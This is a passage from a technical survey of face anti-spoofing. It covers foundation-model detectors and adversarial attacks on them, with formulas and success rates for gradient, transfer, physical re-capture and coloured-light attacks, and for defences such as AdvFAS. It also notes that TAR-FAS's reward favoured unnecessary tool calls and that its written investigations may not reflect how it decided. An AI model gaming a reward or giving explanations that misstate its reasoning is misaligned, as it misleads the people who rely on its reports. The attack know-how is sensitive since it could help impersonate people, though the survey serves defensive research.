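| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 48.0 | 47.1 | 47.3 | 50.0 | 48.1 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Vicuna-7B | 50.0 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 50.0 |

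The best mean error was 31.1%, and six of the 16 models were at or close to chance, with means between 47.9% and 50.2%. Results varied greatly between datasets. InternVL3-8B made few errors on CASIA-FASD but was almost useless on Idiap Replay-Attack, where none of the 16 models had an error below 38%. Some attacks in CASIA-FASD are obvious from the scene, such as when a hand is holding up a photograph, which may explain why a general model can recognise them.

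These failures also have causes other than poor vision. The two LLaVA-NeXT models in the table have the same design but use different language models, Mistral and Vicuna, and their mean errors are 31.1% and 50.0% respectively. The Vicuna version may have given every image the same score. More parameters did not reliably help, since the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL did worse than the 3-billion-parameter version. *Foundation Models for Face Presentation Attack Detection* tested the larger InternVL3-14B and reports its mean error as 35.3% in the results table but 28.8% in the text.

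Otroshi Shahreza and colleagues conclude that prompting an off-the-shelf model is not a viable way to detect attacks, but their results support this only for models of up to 13 billion parameters. They used the image encoders of Qwen3-VL-32B and Qwen2-VL-72B in other experiments but did not prompt the complete models, and the strongest current models may do considerably better. Komaty and colleagues (2025) prompted ChatGPT with and without examples, and Shi and colleagues asked ChatGPT and Gemini to reason step by step.

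Even the zero-shot test used some labelled attacks to set the thresholds. For the results in the table, the labelled images came from a separate part of the same dataset. A badly placed threshold can increase the error even of a model without any anti-spoofing training. When the thresholds came from the other datasets, the mean error rose from 31.3% to 33.4% for InternVL3-8B and from 32.2% to 42.4% for FaceLLM-8B, a version of InternVL3 trained to describe faces.

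The number the model writes may also omit information it has computed. Otroshi Shahreza and colleagues therefore read the scores the model gives to 15 variants of "yes" and 25 of "no" as possible next words, and trained a small network on these 40 values. With InternVL3-8B, this lowered the error to 16.2% when the small network was trained and tested on the same dataset. When it was tested on a different dataset, the error was 36.0%, slightly worse than with prompting alone. The small network had apparently learned patterns specific to its training dataset.

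### A linear probe on frozen features

A linear probe leaves out the language model and uses only the image encoder. The encoder's weights stay fixed, and developers train one layer that turns its output vector $h$ into a probability that the face is live:

$$P(\text{live}\mid x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(w^{T}h+b)}}.$$

Training adjusts only $w$ and $b$, so the probe shows how well a weighted sum of the existing features can separate live faces from fakes.

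*Foundation Models for Face Presentation Attack Detection*, from July 2026, compares 24 frozen encoders in this way. It trains a probe on each MCIO dataset in turn and tests it on all four, giving four within-dataset tests and 12 cross-dataset tests. It also includes two specialist networks with no frozen weights. DeepPixBiS, a 2019 network by George and Marcel, learns to label each region of an image as live or fake. FSFM-FAS was pretrained on unlabelled faces and then trained for anti-spoofing. The table gives mean ACERs in percent.

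| Network | Within a dataset | Across datasets |
|---|---|---|
| InternViT-6B, frozen | 1.6 | 32.0 |
| CLIP ViT-B/32, frozen | 12.6 | 31.6 |
| DINOv3-giant, frozen | 5.7 | 41.8 |
| ViT-MSN-base, frozen | 46.5 | 56.0 |
| DeepPixBiS | 3.4 | 43.1 |
| FSFM-FAS | 4.2 | 37.3 |

InternViT-6B had the lowest error when the training and test data came from the same dataset, ahead of both specialist models, although its 5.5 billion pretrained weights had never been adapted to anti-spoofing. Its features must therefore contain strong evidence of prints and replays. But training the final layer determines which features are used, and a single training dataset provides no way to separate general signs of an attack from peculiarities of that dataset. After training on MSU-MFSD, the error was 4.4% on that dataset, 14.7% on OULU-NPU and 45.3% on Idiap Replay-Attack.

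After training on Idiap Replay-Attack, DeepPixBiS made no errors on that dataset but had an average error of 61.3% on CASIA-FASD, which means it flagged a larger share of live faces than of attacks. Pretraining does not guarantee useful features. ViT-MSN, which was pretrained by matching partly hidden images to typical examples, performed close to chance even when trained and tested on the same dataset.

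CLIP ViT-B/32 had the lowest error across datasets despite being one of the smallest encoders. The benchmark paper suggests that its coarse image patches, 32 pixels wide, make it less sensitive to the details of one dataset. This looks doubtful because CLIP ViT-B/16, which Otroshi Shahreza and colleagues also tested, has patches half as wide but had almost the same error across datasets (31.5%). Its error within a dataset was only 5.9%.

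### Low-rank fine-tuning

Low-rank fine-tuning with LoRA, which DINOFAS also uses, changes the features themselves. Each adapted weight matrix $W$ stays fixed, and training adds the product of two thin matrices to it:

$$\tilde W = W + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA.$$

If $W$ is 768 × 768, it contains 589,824 weights. With a rank of $r=8$, $B$ is 768 × 8 and $A$ is 8 × 768, so together they contain 12,288. The factor $\alpha$ controls the size of the change.

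FoundPAD, from 2025, applies LoRA to CLIP's image encoder while training a live-or-fake output layer. *Context-Predictive Low-Rank Adaptation for Face Presentation Attack Detection* reports that FoundPAD, trained on three MCIO datasets, had a mean HTER of 9.7% with a large version of CLIP and 10.6% with a smaller one. The paper also introduces CP-JEPA, another way of adapting CLIP. CP-JEPA hides 30% of the image patches and trains the network to predict their features from the rest, while also classifying the face.

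CP-JEPA had a mean HTER of 3.74%, compared with 3.97% for the same CLIP encoder trained for just as long without hidden patches. This small improvement came entirely from MSU-MFSD, and the simpler version did slightly better on two of the other datasets. Most of CP-JEPA's success therefore seems to come from CLIP and ordinary LoRA training. The researchers also used labelled images from the unseen dataset to choose which training checkpoint to keep, so all these error rates are probably somewhat too low.

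Otroshi Shahreza and colleagues fine-tuned 30 encoders with LoRA, training on one dataset at a time. This brought the error within a dataset below 1% for many of them, but its effect across datasets varied. The table shows mean ACERs across datasets, in percent.

| Encoder | Frozen | After LoRA |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | 31.5 | 19.8 |
| Encoder of LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 38.9 | 19.8 |
| DINOv2 with registers, giant | 39.7 | 20.4 |
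| InternViT-6B | 32.0 | 39.8 |

*Foundation Models for Face Presentation Attack Detection* describes its frozen results as a lower bound on what each encoder can achieve. However, InternViT-6B did worse on new datasets after LoRA fine-tuning than before. It had the lowest overall error of the 30 frozen encoders but ranked 26th after fine-tuning. Larger encoders tended to do slightly better when frozen, but size hardly mattered after fine-tuning. Otroshi Shahreza and colleagues used the same LoRA settings for every encoder, so the largest ones might do better with settings chosen for them.

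The choice of training dataset could matter more than the choice of encoder. The LLaVA-NeXT encoder had a mean error of 3.5% over all four datasets after training on Idiap Replay-Attack, but 21.4% after training on OULU-NPU, which is larger and covers more cameras. However, several other encoders did worst after training on Idiap Replay-Attack. The 30 encoders and four training datasets give 120 such results, so the best may be partly due to luck.

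LoRA can also adapt the language part of a multimodal model. Otroshi Shahreza and colleagues made 55,534 questions and answers from the OULU-NPU training images. Some asked whether an access gate should reject the image, or whether the attack used paper or a display. They fine-tuned InternVL3-8B on these and 87,636 general questions and answers about faces, keeping the image encoder fixed.

The resulting model, PADLLM, had a mean ACER of 13.6%, compared with 31.3% for InternVL3-8B before fine-tuning. PADLLM's mean includes its 3.2% on OULU-NPU, which supplied the training images. Over the other three datasets, the mean fell from 28.5% to 17.0%, and PADLLM's ACER was 8.3% on CASIA-FASD, 16.2% on MSU-MFSD and 26.6% on Idiap Replay-Attack. Fine-tuning did not change the image encoder, so the encoder's output must already have contained evidence that the original model did not use in its answers.

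PADLLM can also describe an image and name the type of attack, but Otroshi Shahreza and colleagues did not check whether its explanations were correct. The complete InternVL3-8B model took 515 milliseconds, while its image encoder alone took about 2, so an adapted image encoder is much more practical for a phone or a border gate.

Pretrained encoders have also done well on held-out attack types. In tests on SiW-Mv2 that left out one type at a time, CP-JEPA had a mean HTER of 3.4%, and a large CLIP encoder had 3.9%. The CLIP result dates from 2025 and probably comes from *Are foundation models all you need for zero-shot face presentation attack detection?* by Gonzalez-Soler, Tapia and Busch, who tested CLIP and DINO on this dataset. The prompts that Jiang and colleagues trained on live faces alone had a much higher mean, 12.1%. Obfuscation make-up was still difficult, with errors of 12.5%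 for CP-JEPA and 12.8% for CLIP. All these tests used training and test images from the same dataset, so they do not measure how well the encoders detect a new attack recorded with a new camera.

### Training with text

FLIP, published in 2023, applies CLIP's ability to match images with text to anti-spoofing. As Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) explain in *CPG-PAD*, it fine-tunes CLIP by linking face images to phrases such as "a photo of a real face" and "a photo of a fake face". If $v$ is the vector of the image and $t_c$ is the vector of the phrase for class $c$, CLIP's usual similarity formula gives

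$$P(c\mid x) = \frac{\exp\!\left(\cos(v,t_c)/\tau\right)}{\exp\!\left(\cos(v,t_{\text{real}})/\tau\right)+\exp\!\left(\cos(v,t_{\text{fake}})/\tau\right)}.$$

The cosine measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction. The temperature $\tau$ sets how strongly a small difference in cosine affects the result. For example, suppose an image has a cosine of 0.28 with the "real" phrase and 0.25 with the "fake" phrase, and $\tau$ is 0.01. The probability of a fake is then $1/(1+e^{3})$, or about 5%. If the image is a print, training moves its vector towards the "fake" phrase and away from the "real" one.

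The phrases are the same for every customer, so a developer can compute their vectors in advance. The deployed system then needs only CLIP's image encoder, which has 86 million weights.

CFPL (class-free prompt learning) replaces the fixed phrases with prompts that two small transformers generate from each image, so the prompts can reflect the image's content and style. I-FAS instead treats anti-spoofing as answering a question about the image. It connects a large CLIP encoder to a language model with 2.7 billion weights, which gives a verdict and a one-sentence description. Each training image has its own description instead of sharing a phrase with every other fake.

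The next table shows how these methods perform when trained on three MCIO datasets, as listed in the April 2026 benchmark by Feng and colleagues. The last row is their own baseline, a DINOv2 encoder trained without text. All error rates are HTERs in percent.

| Method | MSU-MFSD | CASIA-FASD | Idiap Replay-Attack | OULU-NPU | Mean | Total weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLIP | 4.95 | 0.54 | 4.25 | 2.31 | 3.01 | 170 million |
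| CFPL | 1.43 | 2.56 | 5.43 | 2.50 | 2.98 | 157 million |
| I-FAS | 0.32 | 0.04 | 3.22 | 1.74 | 1.33 | 3.1 billion |
| DINOv2 baseline | 8.86 | 4.49 | 9.81 | 7.35 | 7.63 | 87 million |

The baseline uses a version of DINOv2 with registers, extra learned tokens that store information about the whole image. Without them, a vision transformer may store this information in background patches and give them too much attention. Feng and colleagues fine-tuned every layer. They also added artificial printing and screen artefacts to some live images, relabelled those images as fake, and mixed patches of live faces into fake faces so that the network had to classify small regions separately.

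FLIP's error in the table is less than half that of the DINOv2 baseline, but this advantage may come largely from additional training data rather than from text. *Context-Predictive Low-Rank Adaptation for Face Presentation Attack Detection* lists FLIP's 3.01% among methods that also had CelebA-Spoof in their training data. Adding CelebA-Spoof to CP-JEPA's training data lowered its mean HTER from 3.74% to 2.35%, which is below FLIP's even though CP-JEPA uses no text.

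Otroshi Shahreza and colleagues provide a fairer comparison because they trained several versions of FLIP on the same datasets, one dataset at a time. The version without language guidance had a mean ACER of 28.1% across datasets. Comparing images with phrases lowered this by about two percentage points, to 25.8%, and the full method, which has further training objectives, reached 22.9%.

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues suggest that written phrases might not help more because slight distortions of shape or reflection are harder to put into words than moiré patterns or the edge of a photograph. Their method, CPG-PAD, therefore searches CLIP's visual features for recurring patterns and trains prompts to respond to the parts of the image where these patterns appear.

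### Why the benchmarks disagree

Methods that use text have published errors between 1% and 3%, while every frozen encoder in the July benchmark had errors above 30% across datasets. Results also vary for a single method. FLIP's mean error is 3.0% in the April comparison and 22.9% in the August study by Otroshi Shahreza and colleagues, although both use the four MCIO datasets.

One reason is the number of training datasets. The April figures come from training on at least three, while the July and August studies used one at a time. When training went from three datasets to one, mean HTER rose from 3.7% to 11.4% for CP-JEPA and from 9.7% to 15.5% for the large version of FoundPAD.

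The July benchmark also kept the encoders frozen, while the methods in the April table adapt at least part of the network. With one training dataset, LoRA lowered the error of CLIP ViT-B/16 from 31.5% to 19.8%, but adaptation worsened the result for InternViT-6B.

The studies also chose their thresholds on different data. Feng and colleagues used the test data. The July and August studies used separate images from the training dataset, so their errors include those caused by applying a threshold from one dataset to a new camera.

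CP-JEPA and the plain LoRA version of CLIP ViT-B/16 in the August study start from the same encoder and train on one dataset at a time, but their mean errors are 11.4% and 19.8%. Part of this gap probably arises because CP-JEPA's researchers used labelled images from the new dataset to choose when to stop training. Differences in training also matter. For FoundPAD trained on one dataset, Otroshi Shahreza and colleagues report errors of 32.6% and 34.7% for its two sizes, about twice the 15.5% and 16.8% listed alongside CP-JEPA. Their own LoRA version of the smaller CLIP encoder did much better than FoundPAD in the same study, so they may not have reproduced FoundPAD's best performance.

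A bank would normally adapt the network, train it on as many datasets as it could obtain and fix the threshold before deployment. Neither the April nor the July benchmark tests this combination. A carefully built system's error on prints and replays probably lies between the two sets of results, because the April error rates are too low as a result of how the threshold was set, and the July rates are too high as a result of how the network was trained.

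### A model that uses image-processing tools

Multimodal models tend to detect objects, such as the border of a screen, more easily than fine texture. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Intuition to Investigation*, tried to correct this by giving a model tools for examining an image. Their system, TAR-FAS, starts from InternVL3-8B. It gives a quick verdict, then re-examines the image with one tool at a time before giving a final answer.

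One tool enlarges a chosen part of the face. Others show local texture, edges and the directions of brightness changes. Two more separate the image into coarse and fine patterns, which can reveal the regular grid of a screen. In one example, the quick verdict on a masked face was "spoof", and the model then enlarged the face and examined its texture before confirming it.

Zhang and colleagues trained TAR-FAS in three stages on CelebA-Spoof. It first learned to classify faces and describe them briefly. It then learned to call tools from examples based on 16,172 images, which Gemini 2.5 Pro had written. In the last stage, the model tried several investigations of each image and received a reward for each:

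$$R = 0.1\,R_{\text{quick}} + 0.5\,R_{\text{final}} + 0.4\,R_{\text{tool}}.$$

$R_{\text{quick}}$ and $R_{\text{final}}$ are each 1 for a correct verdict in the right format. If the final verdict is correct, $R_{\text{tool}}$ is meant to add 0.2 for each different tool used. When both verdicts are correct, the reward is 0.84 with three different tools and 0.60 with none.

The model therefore received a higher reward for using several tools, even when they were unnecessary. Gemini had also received the correct answer for each training image, with an instruction not to mention it. As a result, the written investigations may sound convincing without describing how TAR-FAS reached its verdict.

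Zhang and colleagues then tested TAR-FAS on 11 other datasets. The table compares its HTERs with those of I-FAS, which was also trained only on CelebA-Spoof.

| Test data | I-FAS (%) | TAR-FAS (%) |
|---|---|---|
| HKBU-MARs V1+ (masks) | 18.6 | 3.5 |
| CASIA-SURF 3DMask | 6.2 | 2.1 |
| HiFiMask | 28.2 | 18.0 |
| WMCA | 20.1 | 9.8 |
| SiW-Mv2 | 10.9 | 11.7 |
| SiW | 4.0 | 8.4 |
| Rose-Youtu | 5.5 | 3.6 |
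| Four MCIO datasets, mean | 7.7 | 6.5 |
| All 11 datasets, mean | 11.3 | 7.5 |

The largest improvements were on masks. TAR-FAS did only slightly better than I-FAS on the MCIO datasets as a group, and worse on SiW and SiW-Mv2. In the usual MCIO test, which uses three of the datasets for training, the two methods were nearly equal, at 1.30% and 1.33%. That test is now too easy to reveal a difference between them, and it contains no masks.

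The tools seem to make TAR-FAS more accurate. Its mean HTER over the 11 datasets was 10.5% for its quick verdicts and 7.5% for its final ones. The quick verdicts counted for much less in the reward, which may explain part of this difference. But Zhang and colleagues trained another version that could only enlarge the image, and its final verdicts had an error of 10.6%. Allowing up to three tool calls worked better than allowing one, but allowing a fourth made the results slightly worse.

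The test also shows how much the MCIO results depend on familiar training data. On the same four datasets, TAR-FAS had a mean error of 1.3% when it trained on three and was tested on the fourth, and 6.5% when it trained on CelebA-Spoof, although CelebA-Spoof is much larger. FLIP's mean errors in the same two setups were 3.0% and 17.6%.

### Attacks in the pretraining data

The web images used to pretrain these models may include the attacks that a "zero-shot" test treats as new, as may the photographs used to pretrain George and Marcel's vision transformer. Web captions may even name the mask or screen in a picture, which would make the captioned images similar to labelled training examples.

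The models may also have seen some of the test images during pretraining, because CASIA-FASD and Idiap Replay-Attack are publicly distributed. Otroshi Shahreza and colleagues cannot rule this out and advise particular caution with the zero-shot results. If the models had memorised both datasets together with their labels, they should have done well on both. All 16 prompted models did badly on Idiap Replay-Attack, so any exposure to that dataset did not help them much. The 9.2% error of InternVL3-8B on CASIA-FASD is harder to interpret, because it could reflect either prior exposure or attacks that are easy to detect.

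Prior exposure matters when predicting how a detector will handle a fake that nobody had photographed when the pretraining data were collected, though it doesn't make the detector less useful against familiar fakes such as latex masks. A stricter test would use attacks that researchers invented after that date. The nylon masks from 2025 and the faces reflected in glass from 2026 could work for models with older pretraining data.

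## Adversarial perturbations against anti-spoofing networks

To compute an adversarial perturbation, an attacker usually starts with a fake face $x$ that the network detects, and looks for a small change $\rho$ that makes the fake pass as live:

$$\min_{\rho}\; J\big(f(x+\rho),\,\text{live}\big) \quad\text{subject to}\quad \lVert\rho\rVert_p \le \epsilon.$$

The loss $J$ is low when the network $f$ classifies the image as live, and $\epsilon$ limits the size of the change. With $p=\infty$, no pixel may change by more than $\epsilon$. An attacker could also make live faces look fake, but this would only lock customers out. *AdvFAS* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2023) excludes such attacks because they pose little threat to the recogniser.

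### How tiny changes add up

The fast gradient sign method solves the attacker's problem approximately in a single step. If $y$ is the correct label, here "fake", and $\mathcal L$ is the network's loss for that label, the altered image is

$$x' = x + \epsilon\,\text{sign}\big(\nabla_x \mathcal L(f(x),y)\big).$$

The gradient gives the direction in which each pixel must change to increase the loss. Using only its sign changes every pixel by the full $\epsilon$, including those that individually have little effect on the loss.

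Suppose an image has 10,000 pixels with values between 0 and 1, and the spoof score is a weighted sum $s(x)=w^{T}x+b$ in which every weight is either 0.01 or −0.01. The attacker may change each pixel by 2/255, or two steps on the usual brightness scale, which people can hardly see. Darkening the pixels with positive weights and brightening those with negative weights changes the score by

$$\Delta s = -\epsilon\sum_i |w_i| = -\tfrac{2}{255}\times 10{,}000\times 0.01 \approx -0.78.$$

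An adversarial perturbation lowers a print's spoof score from 0.90 to 0.12, so it falls below the threshold of 0.5 and the print is accepted as live, although no single pixel contributes as much as 0.0001 to the change. Random noise of the same size would typically move the score by only about 0.008, because most of the pixels' contributions would cancel out.

A deep network behaves much like a weighted sum when the change to its input is small enough. Stronger attacks take many small steps and recompute the gradient after each. The best-known of these, projected gradient descent (PGD), also trims any change that exceeds $\epsilon$.

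### What the attacker knows

A white-box attacker, such as an insider or anyone attacking a published model, knows the network's structure and weights and can compute its gradients. In a transfer attack, the attacker computes the perturbation on a substitute network and hopes that it also fools the target. In a query attack, the attacker submits images to the target and learns from its outputs, which may be scores or only live-or-spoof decisions.

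Chen and colleagues ran five white-box attacks on three published detectors, using the weights their developers had released. The test images came from WMCA and a dataset of 3D masks. The attacks succeeded 72% to 97% of the time against HRFP, which had won a contest on detecting realistic masks, and 87% to 100% against CMFL, which combines input from several kinds of camera. They succeeded at least 99.6% of the time against DBMNet, which was built to generalise to new domains.

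Yang, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Exposing Fine-Grained Adversarial Vulnerability of Face Anti-Spoofing Models*, tested white-box and transfer attacks. They trained four networks on CelebA-Spoof and attacked them with single gradient-sign steps. They also strengthened the attack with two generators that highlight what the network associates with live and fake faces. These generators were trained against the network. The table shows the percentage of images that each network still classified correctly.

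| Network | Unaltered images | Gradient sign only | Strengthened attack | Strengthened attack, computed on another network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-13 | 94.2 | 61.2 | 28.8 | 11.9–22.9 |
| ResNet-18 | 99.9 | 31.0 | 9.5 | 10.2–11.6 |
| DenseNet-121 | 99.7 | 57.6 | 27.4 | 9.0–37.4 |
| Swin Transformer | 99.9 | 19.8 | 9.6 | 13.0–28.4 |

Keeping the weights secret gave these networks almost no protection, because attacks computed on another network often did as much damage as those computed on the target. However, all four networks had the same training data, which a real attacker may not have. The perturbations were also large, with a limit of 0.2, or 51 brightness steps out of 255 if pixel values run from 0 to 1. In a related test on ResNet-18, the generators alone, without any gradient step, reversed 71% of the decisions.

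Developers often train an anti-spoofing network to estimate depth, reflections or lighting as well, hoping to give it better evidence. In the "fine-grained" part of their study, Yang and colleagues attacked each of these extra outputs separately and measured the effect on the live-or-fake decision. Attacking only the depth estimate lowered accuracy to between 33% and 45%, and attacking only the lighting estimate lowered it to between 23% and 30%. The outputs don't act as independent checks because they share most of the network.

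### Surviving the camera

A successful digital attack does not necessarily help an attacker get past a real system. Zhang, Tondi and Barni (2019), in *Attacking CNN-based anti-spoofing face authentication in the physical domain*, point out that an attacker who can feed pixels into the system doesn't need a perturbation, because an ordinary photograph of the victim would do. A perturbation is more useful to an attacker who has to show the image to the camera.

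Printing or displaying the perturbed image and photographing it again blurs the perturbation and shifts its colours. It also adds new paper grain or screen patterns, which the network has learned to detect, so a perturbation that only removes the traces already in the image will fail.

To allow for this, Zhang and colleagues minimised the average loss over many simulated re-captures $r$:

$$\min_{\rho}\; \mathbb E_{r\sim\mathcal R}\Big[J\big(f(r(x+\rho)),\,\text{live}\big)\Big] + \lambda\lVert\rho\rVert_p.$$

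The simulated re-captures rotated, shifted, rescaled and blurred the image and altered its colours. Each average covered 2,000 distorted versions. The last term penalises large perturbations.

The attack targeted a complete system with a face detector, a recogniser and an anti-spoofing network. The attackers had trained the anti-spoofing network themselves and knew its weights. Its training images came from the same room, screen and type of phone as in the experiment, and it classified 93% of ordinary test images correctly. The attackers prepared 160 fake images of nine people, all of which the network detected before they were altered, and showed the altered versions on a monitor.

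*AdvGen* (Patnaik, Chansoriya and colleagues, 2023) later made a similar comparison with 300 images from OULU-NPU, using both prints and screens. The table gives the success rates from both studies in percent. For the standard attacks in the 2019 study, it shows the stronger of two settings.

| Attack | Zhang and colleagues, digital | Same, after re-capture | Patnaik and colleagues, digital | Same, after re-capture |
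|---|---|---|---|---|
| One gradient-sign step | 85 | 27 | 75 | 23 |
| Repeated steps (BIM) | 100 | 42 | 98 | 41 |
| Attack adapted to re-capture | 100 | 82.5 | 100 | 81 |

The two studies agree closely, although they used different networks and images. Re-capture defeats most ordinary perturbations, but an attacker who plans for it recovers much of the lost success rate. But the perturbations in the 2019 study were far larger than in the linear example. Their signal-to-noise ratio of 22 decibels corresponds to a typical change of about 20 brightness steps. With a smaller change of about 15 steps, the adapted attack still succeeded 75% of the time.

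Many systems allow several attempts. Zhang and colleagues calculated that an attacker with three tries would successfully impersonate a given person 97% of the time on average. The figure would be above 99% if all attempts were equally likely to succeed, but failures were concentrated on certain people. For one person, 12 of the 20 images failed, while none failed for three others.

AdvGen creates perturbations with a generative network instead of searching for one separately for each image. One network learns to turn a live face into a simulated print or replay while preserving the person's identity. Another extracts the physical noise from the simulated fake, and the generator learns to produce a perturbation that withstands this noise and changes of angle. Patnaik and colleagues tested the altered images on ten detectors and report success rates of 75% to 85%. The images also looked much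 more like the originals than competing methods' images did.

It is less clear what an AdvGen attacker needs to know. Patnaik and colleagues' optimisation problem includes the target detector's output, but their loss for training the generator does not. They also don't report how often the detectors accepted ordinary prints and replays of the same 300 images. That rate was probably no more than about 23%, the success rate with the weakest perturbation, so most of AdvGen's success seems to come from the perturbation.

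The recogniser caused only 5% to 7% of the failures in the 2019 study, because the altered picture still showed the victim. An attacker who starts with a picture of someone other than the victim has to fool both networks at once. Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2024) observe in *Adversarial Attacks on Both Face Recognition and Face Anti-spoofing Models* that anti-spoofing networks catch many of the faces altered to fool a recogniser alone. In a physical test by Chen and colleagues, for example, an ordinary anti-spoofing network correctly classified 93% of images of volunteers wearing adversarial 3D faces made to fool a recogniser.

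Zhou and colleagues therefore designed a transfer attack on both networks. A change that strengthens the attack on one network may weaken it on the other, so their method adds a penalty when the gradients of the two substitute networks differ. It also gives the fake's features the style of a live image, with the same operation SSAN uses to exchange styles. They report better results than earlier attacks on images from OULU-NPU and CASIA-FASD.

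### An attack with coloured light

Cao, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking the Threat and Accessibility of Adversarial Attacks against Face Recognition Systems*, question whether a perturbation has to be hard to see. Many access-control cameras are unmonitored, so an obvious but cheap attack may be more dangerous than an invisible one. Their attack, AdvColor, shines coloured light on a printed photograph, and the attacker sees only the network's decisions.

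Because a colour has only three components, the search is much simpler than one over thousands of pixels. In a digital test without simulated camera effects, the search took an average of 34 queries per image. When the colour also had to work under varied lighting, angles and positions, the search took about 24,000. A bank could block that many attempts on one account, but query limits offer less protection if the attacker can search on a substitute network. Some colours also worked on many different photographs, so the attacker may not need a new search for each victim.

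The laboratory tests targeted CDCN++, a network trained on Replay-Attack. It accepted 7% of ordinary prints and 96% of prints under adversarial light in the set-up most favourable to the attack. 88% of the illuminated prints also passed an image-quality check and matched the right person.

Two commercial systems did much better, accepting 10.6% and 3.2% of 500 photographs. Cao and colleagues chose these colours at random instead of optimising them for the two products, so a targeted attack might succeed more often. They don't say how many photographs the products would have accepted in ordinary light, which leaves the effect of the colours uncertain. One product required more of the surroundings in the picture, which exposed the edges of the paper, and the other rejected many images because of the lighting. Such checks can stop an attack even when the anti-spoofing network is vulnerable.

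Cao and colleagues also surveyed 40 people working in industry. 78% thought that attacks with no limit on visible changes were more harmful than nearly invisible ones, and 98% thought they were easier to carry out. Half said customers had already complained of visible attacks. The sample was small and came from an online marketplace for paid tasks, and the respondents had read descriptions of the attacks and their success rates. The survey is better evidence of the respondents' concerns than of how often these attacks occur.

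A more recent optical attack adds a reflected face instead of coloured light. Fitzsimmons and Czajka used neither gradients nor queries. Three detectors accepted 80% to 95% of their images with the reflection at full strength, but accepted 90% to 95% without it, although all the "live" faces were pictures on a laptop screen. Adding the reflection made two of the three detectors more likely to reject the images. The experiment therefore shows a weakness against screen images, but gives no evidence that the reflection helps an attacker get past anti-spoofing.

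### Detectors built on foundation models

A short search of papers from 2025 and 2026 found no test of adversarial perturbations on an anti-spoofing detector built on a foundation model. The April 2026 benchmark *Benchmarking Vision Foundation Models for Domain-Generalizable Face Anti-Spoofing*, for instance, compares such detectors across datasets. The attack studies above mostly used older and much smaller networks.

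CLIP is vulnerable to adversarial perturbations despite its pretraining. A digital attack described in *FoCLIP* (2025) raised the similarity CLIP computes between an image and a chosen text by 27.3% on average. FLIP uses the same kind of similarity to classify faces as live or spoofed. Suppose a printed photo has a cosine similarity of 0.25 with the "real" phrase and 0.28 with the "fake" phrase. At a temperature of 0.01, FLIP would assign it about a 5% probability of being live. If an attack raised the first similarity by 27.3% and left the second unchanged, that probability would rise to about 98%. This is only an illustration, because fine-tuning changes CLIP's features and the attack might not survive re-capture.

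Converting the images to greyscale lowered the similarity scores of the altered images by 63.2% and those of the originals by 8.5%. *FoCLIP* uses this difference to detect tampering, with an accuracy of up to 91%. An attacker who knew of the check could include greyscale versions in the search, as Zhang and colleagues did with simulated re-captures.

Foundation models may also make transfer attacks easier, because many developers start from the same public encoders. When a developer freezes the encoder and trains only a final layer, an attacker who identifies the encoder has nearly all of the detector's weights. Adapting the encoder with LoRA changes its features, but nobody seems to have measured how much protection this provides.

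### Adversarial training and AdvFAS

The usual defence is adversarial training, in which developers attack the network while they train it:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb E_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\lVert\xi\rVert\le\epsilon}\mathcal L\big(f_\theta(x+\xi),y\big)\Big].$$

The inner maximisation finds a damaging perturbation $\xi$ for each training image, and the outer minimisation adjusts the weights $\theta$ so that the network classifies the altered image correctly. In many applications, this training makes a network less accurate on ordinary images. Chen and colleagues found that the loss of accuracy is very large in anti-spoofing. The next table shows their results on WMCA in percent, with accuracy on ordinary images before the slash and accuracy on fakes altered by PGD after it. The middle column gives the ranges over four versions of adversarial training.

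| Network | Ordinary training | Adversarial training | AdvFAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| DepthNet | 91.1 / 22.2 | 22.3–34.9 / 78.7–100 | 87.3 / 92.0 |
| ResNet-18 | 87.6 / 5.6 | 22.3–79.3 / 90.2–100 | 90.3 / 98.0 |
| ResNet-50 | 89.9 / 20.3 | 21.0–30.1 / 94.7–100 | 88.6 / 97.8 |

Adversarial training probably doesn't inherently lower accuracy on ordinary images as much as the middle column suggests. Across the experiments, three different network designs scored exactly 79.27% on ordinary images. A network would get this score by labelling every image fake if fakes made up 79.27% of the test set. Many of the other scores are just above 20.73%, the score for labelling every ordinary image live. Yet these networks detected nearly all the altered fakes.

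The detectors had apparently learned the shortcut of treating perturbed images as fake and unperturbed ones as live. This can happen when developers perturb only the fakes during training, as AdvFAS itself does. Perturbing live faces as well would make the shortcut useless. Adversarial training lowered two other detectors' accuracy on ordinary images from about 92% to between 51% and 74%. Cao and colleagues also found that three standard versions of adversarial training lowered CDCN++'s AUC on ordinary images from 0.98 to between 0.72 and 0.87. The size of the loss depends heavily on how developers carry out the training.

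AdvFAS avoids much of this loss by leaving the detector's ordinary training almost unchanged and adding a second output, the corrector. The detector gives a probability $f(x)$ that the face is live. The corrector gives a number $g(x)$ between 0 and 1, and their product is the final score:

$$\text{ES}(x) = f(x)\,g(x).$$

If the detector is right, $g$ should be 1, which leaves the score unchanged. If it has accepted a fake, $g$ should be 0. For example, a perturbed print with $f=0.9$ and $g=0.1$ gets a final score of 0.09, and the system rejects it. A live face with $f=0.9$ and $g=0.95$ keeps a score of about 0.86. The two scores are coupled because an attacker has to raise both at once.

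Chen and colleagues prove that these scores separate right decisions from wrong ones if $g$ is close enough to its ideal value. If its error is at most $\delta/2$ and the detector's score exceeds $1/(2-\delta)$, a correctly accepted live face has a final score above one half and a wrongly accepted fake has one below it. But an attacker tries to make $g$ wrong, so the proof assumes an accuracy that is in doubt under attack. The corrector also cannot reverse the rejection of a live face that the detector scores at 0.3, because it multiplies the score by at most 1. Chen and colleagues' argument for correcting such rejections would require a larger $g$ than their definition allows.

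In tests with PGD, AdvFAS detected 92% to 98% of altered WMCA fakes, with little loss in performance on ordinary images. It detected 75% to 90% of fakes with visible adversarial patches. In a physical test with adversarial paper glasses on a mask, its accuracy was 88%, compared with 20% for a network with ordinary training. On the adversarial 3D faces made to fool a face recogniser, however, its accuracy was 78%, compared with 93% for the undefended network.

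### Attackers who know the defence

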